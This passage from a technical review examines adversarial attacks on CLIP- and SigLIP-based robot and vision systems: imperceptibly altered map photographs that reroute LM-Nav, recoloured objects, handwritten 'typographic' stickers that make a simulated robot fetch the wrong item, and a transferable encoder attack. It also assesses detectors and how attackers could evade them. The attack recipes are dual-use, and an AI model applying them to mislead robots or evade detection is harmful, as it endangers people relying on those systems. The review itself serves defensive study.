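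If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, no similarity score can differ by more than 0.1. If the best label for t leads the others by more than 0.2, x′ therefore gets that label too. There is no such simple bound for a language model, where a small difference might change one word and, with it, the rest of the answer. But two ordinary photographs of the same church also have different embeddings, and a good VLM calls both of them a church. The attacker probably needs to bring the embedding of x′ only about that close to the embedding of t, unless the remaining gap lies in a direction that ordinary photographs never produce. Differences in resizing or cropping add to the gap, as do compressed releases such as the 8-bit version of Gemma 4's smaller image encoder.

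Fine-tuning is a more serious obstacle because it replaces E with a new encoder, and two images that match under E are not guaranteed to match under the new one. They may stay close together after a little extra training, but may well not after training on two trillion tokens, as with Qwen3-VL. Lu and colleagues observe that earlier adversarial patches against robot models, which are visible patterns placed in the camera's view, lost much of their effect on fine-tuned versions and on unfamiliar models.

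The argument no longer applies when the victim uses a wholly different encoder, and transfer then depends on how similar the two encoders' features are. They may be largely similar. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the visual features of one robot model to those of another, and it accounted for about 65% of the variation. They also prove that, if such a map holds well enough, a large shift in the surrogate's features forces some shift in the victim's. This does not guarantee that the victim's features land near those of t, so it is stronger evidence that an attacker can confuse an unknown encoder than that they can steer it. Connections between the encoders' training data may also help the attacker. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that the makers of LAION, a public dataset used to train open copies of CLIP, filtered it with OpenAI's original model, which therefore influenced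 what the copies were trained on.

Extra inputs also weaken the argument, because h then depends on more than E(x). If an image matches t only under SigLIP, OpenVLA still receives DINOv2 features that fit the original picture. *DINO-WAM* uses two camera views and readings of the robot's own position. How much protection extra inputs give depends on what h does when they disagree and whether the attacker can manipulate all of them. Both of OpenVLA's encoders are public, so an attacker can search for an image that deceives both at once, though this search is harder.

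### Inherited flaws and tampered components

"Supply-chain attack" usually implies that someone tampered with a component before it reached its users. A tampered encoder might contain a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Iranmanesh and Liu use the term this way for two attacks, TrojanRobot and LoRATK, which plant backdoors through add-on parts of a robot's software or of a model.

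An attacker can deceive a system that uses CLIP by giving it an altered image, without tampering with the encoder. OpenAI released the encoder it meant to release and users downloaded it intact, but it was already sensitive to small coordinated changes in an image. Such a flaw can also pass through a series of models. IBM's *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), a model for searching document pages, took its SigLIP 2 encoder from another IBM model, Granite Vision 5.0. Training along the way may have changed how the encoder responds to a given adversarial image, but someone who builds a search tool on the result could easily not know that it contains SigLIP.

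The two risks require different checks. A digital signature or a comparison of file fingerprints can reveal that someone has altered an encoder since its release, and replacing it with a clean copy solves the problem. These checks don't help with an inherited flaw, because the clean copy has it too. A matching fingerprint even confirms that the victim's encoder is identical to the attacker's surrogate.

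## Altered map images that send a navigation robot to the wrong place

The shared-encoder argument is easiest to test on a system like LM-Nav, which uses CLIP unchanged and only to match the landmarks in written directions to photographs on a map. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) at Florida State University made nearly invisible changes to some of those photographs, and LM-Nav then planned different routes. The attackers' copy of CLIP had the same weights as the victim's, so the attack did not have to transfer to a different model.

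### How LM-Nav plans a route

Shah, Osiński and colleagues (2022) built *LM-Nav* from three existing models without training any of them further. The language model GPT-3 turns an instruction into an ordered list of landmarks, such as "a stop sign", then "a white truck". CLIP (ViT-L/14) scores how well each landmark matches each photograph on the map. A navigation model called ViNG estimates the driving time between places and later steers the robot from one to the next.

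An operator first drives the robot around the area to record photographs and GPS positions. Each recorded place becomes a node of the map, and LM-Nav links pairs of nodes that the robot can drive between. CLIP then works only with the stored photographs. A remote computer plans the whole route before the robot sets off, so anyone able to alter the photographs can change the route.

The planner looks for a route that passes good matches in the right order without driving too far. Let Q(i, v) be the best score of any route that ends at node v after finding the first i landmarks. D(v, w) is the estimated driving time between neighbouring nodes v and w, and α is the penalty per unit of time. Q(0, v), the score before the first landmark, is minus the penalty for the quickest drive from the start to v. For each landmark ℓ_i after that,

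Q(i, v) = max { Q(i−1, v) + CLIP(v, ℓ_i), max over neighbours w of [ Q(i, w) − α D(v, w) ] }

The first option counts v as landmark i. In the second, the robot drives to v from a neighbour w, on a route that already includes landmark i. After the last landmark, the planner picks the highest-scoring node as the destination and traces the route back.

Suppose an instruction mentions a stop sign and then a white truck, and the map has three nodes. The robot starts at A, next to the stop sign. The truck is at B, and C is an unrelated place. B and C are each one link away from A, and driving along a link subtracts 2 from the total score. CLIP scores the stop sign at 25 for A and at 20 for B and C. If the planner matches the stop sign to A, the total is 25 at A and 23 after driving to B or C. Matching the stop sign to B or C instead would give only 18 there, so the planner keeps the 23. The destination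 then depends on how CLIP scores each node for the truck.

| Node | Total after the stop sign | Truck score, original photographs | Final total | Truck score, altered photographs | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 25 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| B (truck) | 23 | 26 | 49 | 20 | 43 |
| C (attacker's target) | 23 | 21 | 44 | 28 | 51 |

With the original photographs, B has the highest total, so the robot drives to the truck. An attacker who wants to send the robot to C alters two photographs, raising C's truck score from 21 to 28 and lowering B's from 26 to 20. C now has the highest total, so the robot drives there instead. Judging by its scores, LM-Nav has found both landmarks.

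The driving penalty saves time and also rules out many of CLIP's false matches, because they are far away. When Shah and colleagues tried a planner that took CLIP's best match for each landmark without the penalty, the share of successful plans fell from 0.9 to 0.6 on their smaller map and from 0.8 to 0.2 on the larger one, so CLIP's best match is evidently often wrong. An attacker's false landmark also has to overcome this penalty.

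### Making a photograph match a landmark it does not show

The attack relies on a search called embedding matching, which the same group had described in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024). Let f be the image encoder, x₀ the stored photograph, Δx the change to it and g the embedding that the attacker wants. The search reduces

L(Δx) = ½ |f(x₀ + Δx) − g|²

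and its gradient is approximately

Jᵀ (f(x₀ + Δx) − g)

The bracket shows how far each number in the embedding still is from its target. J is a table of how strongly each of those numbers responds to each pixel value, and multiplying by Jᵀ converts the remaining errors into changes to the pixels. The target g can be the embedding of another photograph or of a phrase such as "a white truck".

This search rarely fails. Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, tried it on ImageBind, a model whose image encoder comes from an open copy of CLIP. They took 13,394 photographs in ten classes and altered each one to match the embedding of a typical image from each of the other nine classes, for more than 120,000 pairs. Every match succeeded without a visible change, and a typical search reached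 a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the target. ImageBind had classified 99.38% of the original photographs correctly, but it classified none of the altered versions correctly. The attack is easier because the embedding has only 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the image has pixel values.

To redirect LM-Nav, Islam and colleagues first choose which nodes it should wrongly identify as the landmarks. They pick a target node, find the shortest path to it from the start, and assign the landmarks in order to nodes along that path. They always assign the last landmark to the target. For the others, they prefer nodes whose photographs already somewhat resemble the landmark, since these need less alteration.

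They then alter the photographs, using embedding matching to move each chosen node towards the text of its landmark. Some other nodes may still score higher for that landmark, including its real location. The method moves each of these nodes towards the embedding of the map photograph that least resembles the landmark. Raising the chosen nodes' scores first leaves fewer other scores to lower, so fewer photographs have to be altered.

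One of the attacked routes included a fire hydrant, a landmark that CLIP had failed to recognise in Shah and colleagues' driving tests. An altered photograph may therefore match a landmark better than an unaltered photograph of that landmark. Islam and colleagues point out that a map's owner could use the same method to make real landmarks easier for CLIP to find.

### Every route changed, but many missed the attacker's target

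The experiment used two of LM-Nav's own maps, with 278 and 241 nodes. Each node holds a front and a rear photograph from the robot's cameras. Islam and colleagues attacked ten routes on each map and altered the map separately for each route.

| Measure | 278-node map | 241-node map |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that ended somewhere other than the intended place | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen nodes that LM-Nav accepted as the landmarks | 91.7% | 79.9% |
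| Overlap between the attacker's route and the planned route | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Routes that ended at the attacker's target | 90% | 30% |

The 100% figure counts any wrong destination as a success. In the last row, with ten routes per map, nine routes reached the attacker's target on one map and three on the other. In the remaining eight, the attack spoiled the user's route without sending the robot where the attacker wanted. That would satisfy an attacker who only wants deliveries to fail, but not one who wants to steal the robot.

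Islam and colleagues attribute the misses to the way LM-Nav adds up scores. A node altered to resemble an early landmark sometimes scores well on later ones too, and its total can then exceed the target's. Map size is unlikely to explain the difference in results between the maps, since 278 and 241 nodes are close. LM-Nav also did not plan worse on the smaller map before the attack. Shah and colleagues measured a planning success of 0.9 there and 0.8 on the larger one.

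In the three-node example, suppose that making A's photograph look more like a stop sign also raises its truck score from 20 to 27. Even if its stop-sign score stays at 25, A's total becomes 52, while C's is 51. The planner counts A as both landmarks, and the robot stays where it is. C is still the better match for the truck, by 28 to 27, but that 1-point lead is smaller than the 2 points the planner subtracts for the drive.

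The same condition holds for any map. A route can continue from an earlier node to the target and keep the score it has built up, minus the penalty for the drive between them. The target can therefore lose to the earlier node only if its lead on the final landmark is no larger than that penalty. The attack lowers a rival node's score only when it is higher than the target's, so the target gets the highest score for its landmark but not necessarily a large enough lead. An attack that took the penalty into account might get the robot to the target more often, so the 30% figure is weak evidence that LM-Nav resists steering.

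This explains how a route can miss, but not why more routes missed on the smaller map. Perhaps the landmarks in that map's instructions were more alike. If routes were independent and equally likely to arrive on either map, a gap at least as wide as nine against three would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

The alterations were small on average. Structural similarity between the original and altered photographs, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.975 for photographs matched to another image and 0.962 for those matched to a text. The peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged 42.86 and 40.45 decibels, which corresponds to typical changes of about 1.8 and 2.4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Unlike a perturbation budget, these averages don't limit how much a single pixel can change.

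### What the attacker has to control already

The attacker needs CLIP's weights, which are public, and write access to the stored photographs, which is much harder to get. The method also requires the map's links and driving times. The researchers had this information because Shah and colleagues published their planning code and maps, but a company could keep its maps private. The attacker must also know the landmarks in the instruction, because the search changes the photographs to match those texts more closely. A robot that repeats the same delivery round is therefore more exposed than one that gets new directions every day.

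LM-Nav planned these routes on a laboratory computer from recorded data, and no robot drove them. A robot would probably have followed most of the altered plans. In Shah and colleagues' outdoor tests, planning succeeded in 90% of cases on one map and 80% on the other, and the robot completed the instruction in 80% of cases on both, so it carried out nearly every good plan. However, ViNG steers towards the stored photographs, and the experiment does not show whether changes aimed at CLIP also disturb ViNG.

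Someone who can rewrite the map has simpler options than making imperceptible changes to its images. They could swap the photographs of two nodes, which would mislead CLIP without any search for a perturbation and would work just as well against a hardened encoder. They might also be able to edit the links between nodes or the finished route. Imperceptible changes mainly help such an attacker avoid detection, because a person who inspects the map still sees the right photograph for each place.

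Keeping the photographs nearly unchanged probably also helps the robot reach the attacker's target. If a node's photograph came from another street, ViNG would be navigating toward a view that does not exist there, and the robot might get lost on the way.

Imperceptible changes would matter most where the attacker can submit photographs but cannot edit anything else. Suppose several companies pool their robots' photographs in one map, and a reviewer checks that each photograph shows the right place. The reviewer would reject a photograph of the wrong street but accept an altered photograph of the right one. Islam and colleagues did not study this scenario, but it is a more convincing use of their method than an attack by an intruder with full control of the map.

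The owner can detect altered photographs by storing a digital fingerprint of each one when the robot records it. Changing a single pixel value changes the fingerprint, so this check catches an imperceptible change as easily as a crude one. It works because an altered photograph, unlike the flaw in CLIP itself, has a clean original to compare it with. The check does not help with photographs altered before the owner received them, or against an attacker who changes the scene in front of the camera, an approach that Islam and colleagues suggest but did not test.

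### Detecting altered photographs by adding noise

Without a trusted original, the owner has to judge the photograph itself. Islam and colleagues propose adding slight random noise to it and measuring how far CLIP's embedding moves. They base this on the observation that altered photographs are much more sensitive to such noise than originals, so their embeddings should move further. Salman and colleagues had seen a similar sensitivity in ImageBind but did not explain its cause. With noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁵ and a movement threshold of 0.203, the detector was 96.3% accurate on a balanced set of 278 nodes.

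An attacker alters only a few nodes, so a real map would not be evenly split between altered and untouched ones. Suppose five of 278 nodes are altered and the detector errs on 3.7% of both altered and untouched nodes. It would flag about ten untouched nodes along with the five altered ones, and the owner could not tell them apart by looking at the photographs. The owner could send the robot to photograph all fifteen places again, which is reasonable for one map but a lot of work for a fleet of robots with hundreds of maps.

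The noise level is also surprisingly low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 10⁻⁵ is about 1/400 of one brightness step, and saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the noise. Islam and colleagues report that their detector works for noise between 10⁻⁷ and 0.002. Salman and colleagues had earlier tested a related detector on ImageBind. That detector checks whether noise changes the label that the model gives an image. It did no better than chance at 0.02 and made no errors from 0.04 to 0.3. At 0.9 it again did no better than chance, because noise that strong also changes the labels of untouched images. The two working ranges do not overlap, though they need not, since the detectors measure different things.

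Later experiments support the choice of stronger noise. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that under weak noise the embeddings of attacked images move less than those of clean ones, the reverse of what the navigation detector assumes. They call this "false stability". Their explanation is that the attack has already pushed the image far in the directions the encoder is most sensitive to, so a little random noise has less effect there. Attacked images move further than clean ones only under stronger noise.

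In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) saw the same reversal with several kinds of attack and noise, and they saw it in the original CLIP ViT-L/14, which LM-Nav uses. Attacked images moved slightly less than clean ones under weak noise and much more under strong noise. The noise levels they chose for detection fall within the 0.04 to 0.3 range that worked on ImageBind, if both groups measured pixels on the same scale.

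These findings cast doubt on the navigation detector without refuting it. The attacks in both studies mostly pushed an image away from its correct label, whereas Islam and colleagues moved photographs towards a chosen embedding. The weak noise that Xing and colleagues describe was also at least 200 times stronger than 10⁻⁵. Still, when noise is small enough, an embedding should move in proportion to it, so it would be odd for the order of clean and attacked images to reverse again at a much lower noise level. A defender has better grounds for trusting a detector that uses strong noise.

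Strong noise also causes false alarms. Malik and colleagues use their detector to decide which images to correct, and it left 90.34% of clean images alone. At that rate, it would flag about 27 of 278 clean photographs. The difference between clean and attacked images also largely disappears in hardened encoders, so an owner who switches to one loses this way of detecting attacks.

Some newer detectors use signals other than movement under noise. The one in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares an image with a set of related captions, because detectors based on embedding distance alone tend to assume that all attacks shift an embedding in a similar way. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), the defender edits one layer of CLIP so that a chosen internal signal stays near zero for clean images and rises for attacked ones. The signal's values for 1,000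 clean and 1,000 attacked images overlapped substantially before the edit and were clearly separate after it.

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for photographs that evade it. Against the noise detector, the attacker could add random noise at every step of the search and look for a photograph whose embedding stays near the target anyway. That embedding would then move little when the owner added noise. Such a photograph might need larger pixel changes, and the attacker might not find one whose changes are invisible. Islam and colleagues tested their detector only on photographs that weren't designed to evade it.

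Tests of related defences suggest that such attackers often succeed. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) presents a defence that flips and rotates an image, checks whether its embedding always shifts in the same direction, and corrects the embedding if it does. With this defence, CLIP correctly classified an average of 76.67% of attacked images across six datasets when the attacker did not know about the defence. Accuracy fell to 24.25% when attackers designed their images to avoid triggering the correction, and to 7.21% when they deliberately triggered and exploited it. Accuracy with the method of Xing and colleagues, which also corrects images that its detector flags, fell from 16.46% to 1.28% in the same tests.

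The fall to 24.25% is the closer comparison for LM-Nav, because a detector that only raises an alarm makes no correction for the attacker to exploit. Designing an image to avoid such a correction took about 0.65 seconds, but someone altering stored map photographs could spend far longer on each one, since the robot does not need them until its next trip.

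## Objects and printed words that mislead robots through the camera

An attacker who cannot edit a robot's stored map images can still change what its camera sees. The attacker can recolour a piece of furniture with a pattern computed from an encoder's gradients, or write a word on a piece of paper and leave it where the robot will pass.

A pattern that must mislead CLIP through a camera is harder to compute than one added to a stored photograph. Someone who edits a map knows every pixel value that CLIP will receive, but a moving robot's camera captures the same chair from many angles and distances, so a pattern that works in one picture may fail in the next.

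### Recolouring an object for many viewpoints

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, deal with this by treating the object as a set of coloured points in space. They find the object in the robot's recorded images and use depth readings to work out where each of its pixels lies. A point on the back of a chair then has one colour, which appears in every picture that shows it. The search looks for a colour change δ that reduces

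L_3D(O + δ, O) + Σ_v w_v L_2D(O_v + δ_v, T)

Here O is the object, O_v is its appearance from viewpoint v, δ_v is the colour change seen from that viewpoint, and T is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the object close to its original colours and shape. The second is small when the encoder's features for the object resemble its features for both a picture of a real T and the words for it, and the background's features are unchanged. The weight w_v is larger for viewpoints that show the object large and clear.

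Viewpoints can conflict, because a change that makes the front of a chair look more like a table may spoil the effect from the side. The method therefore handles the viewpoints one at a time. If an update for a new viewpoint disturbs the result for the previous one too much, the method rejects the update and retries with a smaller weight or a tighter limit on the change. It skips viewpoints that keep causing conflicts.

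Xie and colleagues attacked four navigation systems: VLMaps, CoW, CLIP-Fields and ORION. Some of these are only loosely CLIP-based. VLMaps, for example, takes its visual features from LSeg, which uses CLIP's text encoder but has its own image encoder. In each system, the robot compares visual features with the name of the target object and drives to the best match, so a robot sent to a table can drive to a chair whose features resemble a table's.

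The researchers ran all the tests in Habitat, a simulator that uses scans of real buildings. For each system and set of scans, they chose 20 scenes, ten objects per scene and ten instructions per object. They put the altered colours into the recorded images and rebuilt the robot's map from them, without painting or printing anything. The results show that one consistent colouring can mislead an encoder from many sides, but not that paint would reproduce it accurately enough under real lighting. The attack survived digital shearing, scaling, noise and brightness changes, though shearing and noise weakened it more than brightness did. Its perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the 4/255 common in attacks on single images.

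In one example, a system that had recognised a chair with a score of 0.44 labelled the altered chair a table with a score of 0.81. AdvCLIP, an earlier method that computes a separate patch for each picture, cut the chair's score to 0.13 but did not work from new viewpoints. Xie and colleagues report that their method disrupted navigation more than earlier attacks did and mostly left trips to other objects unaffected. They count a trip as successful if the robot stops within a metre of the right object. Misreading the last object in an instruction spoiled only that goal, but misreading the first sent the robot to the wrong area, where it was less likely to find the later objects.

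The attack worked best on the encoder it was designed for. Switching to another image encoder in the same family, such as a different size of CLIP, reduced its performance by at most 25.0%. Its effect fell much more on a navigation system with a different vision-language model, to about the level that earlier attacks reach with full access to their target. An attacker therefore gains a considerable advantage from knowing which encoder a robot uses, but may still do some damage after guessing wrong.

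### Steering a robot whose encoder is not the point

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, also recolour objects, but to change the robot's decisions instead of the object's label. They use a differentiable renderer, a program that draws pictures from a 3D model and calculates how each surface colour affects each pixel. This lets them follow the gradient from the robot's next move back through its picture of the room to the colours of an object such as a sofa, and adjust those colours to make the attacker's chosen moves more likely. They optimise the colours over several recorded trips past the sofa so that the attack also works for instructions the attacker has not seen.

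The attack targeted an agent called HAMT. Its image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), the same network design as CLIP's ViT-L/14, but it does not necessarily have the same weights. The attack did not rely on a shared encoder, because the researchers had the whole agent's weights and computed gradients through all of it. The experiment therefore gives evidence about attackers who have a full copy of the robot's software, but little about those who have only a public encoder.

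The researchers tested two attacks, one to make the agent stop at the object and one to send it along a chosen route. They ran both in simulations of scanned buildings, with instructions from the R2R and RxR collections. RxR has longer instructions and routes.

| Outcome on new instructions | R2R, original object | R2R, altered object | RxR, original object | RxR, altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
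| Stopped at the object (stop attack) | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Ended at the attacker's destination (route attack) | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Reached the attacker's destination at any point (route attack) | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Completed the user's instruction (route attack) | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

As in the attack on LM-Nav's map, disrupting a trip was easier than controlling where it ended. On RxR the agent reached the attacker's destination in 79% of cases but usually continued past it. Yang and colleagues think RxR's long routes trained the agent to keep going, which would also explain why the stop attack worked so poorly there. The 79% rate might be enough for a thief who only needs a delivery robot to come past, although the agent passed the same spot in 35% of cases without an attack.

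The conditions favoured the attacker. Each object filled at least 40% of one of the agent's views, and its colours could change by up to 30% of their full range, which a person could well notice. The attacker also needed a 3D model of the building and the agent's weights. The weights may be less of an obstacle, since *AdvNav* (2026) presents an attack on navigation agents that works without gradients.

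### Why CLIP treats a written word as evidence

An attacker can mislead CLIP with a written word, which takes no computation. According to the credits of Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested looking for attacks based on this. The group found that text in a picture could override the object beside it, and named this a typographic attack. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, as The Decoder reported at the time. In another example from the paper, a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times scored 95.5% for iPod and 0.2% for meerkat.

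OpenAI traced the effect to individual units inside CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to pictures of spiders, to the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so dollar signs can make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank.

CLIP's training probably explains why such units exist. A photograph of a bakery often includes a sign that says "bakery", and its caption often contains the same word. An encoder that can read the sign will match the picture to its caption more reliably, and the training loss rewards a correct match whether the encoder used the bread or the sign. The written word and the object it names therefore move the embedding in similar directions. Iranmanesh and Liu cite later work that located part of the mechanism in the second half of the encoder, where a few specialised components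 pass information about written text into the summary embedding.

If an encoder has learned to recognize written English words during training, writing "taxi" beside a clock moves the image's embedding towards "taxi". The attacker therefore doesn't need gradients, the victim's weights or a surrogate model. Large letters also stay legible from many angles. The same note can mislead two encoders that were trained separately, because both learned from captions that repeat the words in pictures.

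The way robots use CLIP makes the problem worse. The caption "an apple with a note that says iPod" would describe the photograph better than "an apple" or "an iPod". But a robot told to fetch an iPod compares its camera images only with the name of its goal, so CLIP never scores the better caption.

### Handwritten notes against CLIP, SigLIP and chat models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely encoders share this weakness. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 pictures. The researchers made a second version of each picture with the word covered. Each of 99 encoders then had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average when the word was visible. The notes were physical, but the study did not test any robots.

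The group ran a similar two-choice test on chat models.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.14% | 40.14% |
| Open copy of CLIP, ViT-B/16, trained on LAION | 98.71% | 69.16% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 97.24% | 58.05% |
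| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.42% | 81.67% |

SigLIP has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The SigLIP and CLIP models in the table differ in training data as well as in loss, so the data may explain part of the gap. The gap was much smaller between models trained on the same images, with SigLIP right 75.80% of the time and CLIP 69.04%. The weakness can also reach a downstream system. The smallest tested version of Gemma 3, which keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen, did about as badly as the smaller LLaVA.

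The choice of training data mattered more than the choice between the two losses. The same CLIP design scored from 68.39% to 91.82% depending on its dataset. An encoder trained on an unfiltered collection of web images scored 88.72%, but one trained on a subset selected with OpenAI's CLIP scored 71.15%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter seems to pass on the weakness. This is plausible, because OpenAI's CLIP rates a picture highly when it displays the words of its own caption, so the filter keeps such pictures. The new encoder would then learn to rely on written words without inheriting any of CLIP's weights. However, unfiltered data also tends to produce weaker encoders, and an encoder that reads badly will resist written words for that reason alone.

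The LLaVA results fit the shared-encoder argument less well. All the LLaVA models in the test use the same OpenAI encoder, which was right only 33.85% of the time by itself, yet the 34-billion-parameter version reached 84.85%. The argument requires the altered picture to have the same features as a picture of the false object, and adding a note beside a clock doesn't achieve that. The features still represent both the clock and the word "taxi", and a better language model can often identify which one the question is about. A robot that uses only CLIP's similarity score has no language model to do this.

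Larger models were not always more robust, though. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, lost fewer than three points.

### A simulated household robot that fetched the sticker

In May 2026, Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether a written word could make a robot pick up the wrong thing. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in the Habitat simulator in which a robot has to find an object and carry it to another piece of furniture. The standard robot recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which the researchers say written words do not mislead. They therefore added a frozen CLIP encoder to make the final identification, as a stand-in for robots that already depend on CLIP. They also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent that is built on CLIP but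 cannot pick things up.

In the modified robot, DETIC draws a box around each object and CLIP compares the contents with the name of the goal. The true goal scored between 0.28 and 0.30 in cosine similarity and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so the researchers set the threshold for a match at 0.28. A sticker with the word "cup" on it scores in the same range as a cup. Raising the threshold enough to reject the sticker would make the robot reject the cup too.

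The standard robot is not very capable, which limited the experiment. In 1,199 trial tasks without stickers, it failed to find the object 860 times and completed the task only ten times. In another 49, it failed only when putting the object down. The researchers used these 59 tasks because the robot could do everything up to the last step, so any new mistake could be attributed to the sticker. In each, they placed one sticker with the goal's name in plain view along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object.

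The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). It delivered that object in seven of them, and in the other 33 it carried the object to the right furniture but failed to put it down. The sticker had no effect on the robot's behaviour in the remaining 19 tasks, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to poor viewing angles and obstructions that kept CLIP's score below the threshold. They call 67.8% exact because they tested every suitable task, but it only roughly indicates how often the attack would work on other tasks. Even if those tasks were of the same kind, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 78% because of sampling error alone.

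The error arose at the start of the task, when CLIP first labelled the sticker as the goal. The robot saved that label in its 3D map. Sometimes it explored for several more seconds before returning to the saved position. In all 40 cases it grasped there without checking the label again, even though the sticker was in view. The study records these as failures at the final, placing stage, but by then the robot had been carrying the wrong item for some time.

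The result is less alarming than the percentage suggests, because in 37 of the 40 cases the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator lets a robot grasp anything close enough, without modelling contact, but a real gripper might not be able to lift a sticker off a table. The other three cases are more worrying: a knife stood in front of the sticker, CLIP read the word in the background of the same box, and the robot picked up the knife.

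Iranmanesh and Liu argue that robots built on SigLIP, such as OpenVLA, inherit the problem. The photographs of sticky notes are evidence that SigLIP has it when used as a classifier, but the household experiment did not include OpenVLA. OpenVLA also has a second encoder, DINOv2, which was trained without captions, and that training did not reward linking a word to the thing it names in any comparable way. Testing OpenVLA itself could show whether it has the problem.

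Written signs have misled physical robots in other work. Iranmanesh and Liu report that CHAI, an attack on robots controlled by vision-language models, succeeded more than 87% of the time in experiments with real vehicles. CHAI optimises the wording and appearance of its signs, so it takes more than writing a sign by hand. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes CHAI as a way of hijacking commands, so it may exploit a different weakness, in which the model reads a sign correctly but wrongly obeys it. That paper's own attack uses text in the scene to trigger needlessly long reasoning, which slows the robot down.

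### Stopping a word from becoming an action

Two defences change how CLIP handles written words. Defense-Prefix places a learned token before each object name in the text encoder and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Dyslexify switches off the components of the image encoder that pass written text into the summary embedding, without retraining. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, both reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. An encoder that reads less could also make a kitchen robot more likely to confuse salt with sugar, since the label may be the only visible difference.

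Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with one that had been more resistant to the sticky notes, keeping the language model, training data and training method the same. The new model was not clearly more resistant, and its overall performance fell. They describe the experiment as preliminary and suggest that a resistant encoder may need further adaptation before the finished model benefits.

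Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards outside the encoder, none of which they tested:

- The robot could require several views of an object before saving its label. This should help when one unlucky camera angle causes the mistake, but a clearly written sticker is legible from several angles.
- It could run CLIP again just before grasping. In their own experiment the sticker was still in view at that moment, so CLIP would quite likely have made the same mistake twice.
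- It could detect printed text in the picture and treat CLIP's answer as unreliable until something else confirms it. This addresses the cause more directly, but cereal boxes and medicine bottles would also trigger the check.

The last safeguard is to check CLIP's label against that of a second model that does not confuse printed words with objects. The modified HomeRobot already had such a model, DETIC, but discarded its label whenever CLIP was confident. Requiring the two labels to agree before a grasp would probably have prevented many of the 40 errors. However, the robot could then fetch only objects that DETIC recognises, losing some of CLIP's flexibility.

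## One altered image that degrades more than twenty models

The attacks on robots each targeted systems that do one kind of job. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether photographs altered with a public CLIP encoder would also mislead systems built for different jobs. The Oxford group chose 20 systems (26 if versions with different encoders count separately) that label the parts of a picture, find objects in it, describe it or answer questions about it. The attack needed only the public encoder, which some of the systems may also contain. It did not query the systems or use information about their tasks.

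### Turning every part of an image away from its meaning

The method, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), works on the encoder's internal features. CLIP's ViT-B/16 divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and passes them through 12 layers. In every layer each patch has its own list of numbers, and one further list summarises the whole image. PRM searches for pixel changes that reduce

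L = Σ_l Σ_p cos(f_lp, f′_lp)

Here f_lp is the list for patch p in layer l of the original image, and f′_lp is the corresponding list for the altered image. The summary list counts as one more patch. Each cosine starts near 1 and falls as the features turn away from their original direction. PRM is untargeted, so an attacker can use it to spoil a system's answer but not to choose the new one.

Some earlier attacks increased the distance between the two sets of features instead, but distance can grow without any change in direction. Suppose a patch has the features (4, 3). Changing them to (8, 6) moves them a distance of 5 but keeps their direction the same. Changing them to (0, 5) moves them only about 4.5 but lowers their cosine similarity with the original to 0.6. CLIP learned by comparing directions, so the second change probably alters the meaning more. The segmentation model SAN scored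 34.34 under a distance-based attack and 6.13 under PRM, with the same surrogate used for both.

PRM covers all patches and layers because the attacker doesn't know which of them a victim uses. Attacking only the summary lists cut the score of another segmentation model, CAT-Seg, from 46.17 to 22.24, while attacking everything cut it to 4.23. Hu and colleagues also resized the image at random during the search, since victims accept different image sizes. The resizing made a large difference for some victims, one of which scored 28.70 without it and 4.35 with it.

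### Results on four tasks

Each task has its own score, and higher is better in every case:

- Segmentation models assign every pixel to a class named in text. For each class, mean intersection over union (mIoU) takes the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap and divides it by the area that either one covers. It then averages over the classes.
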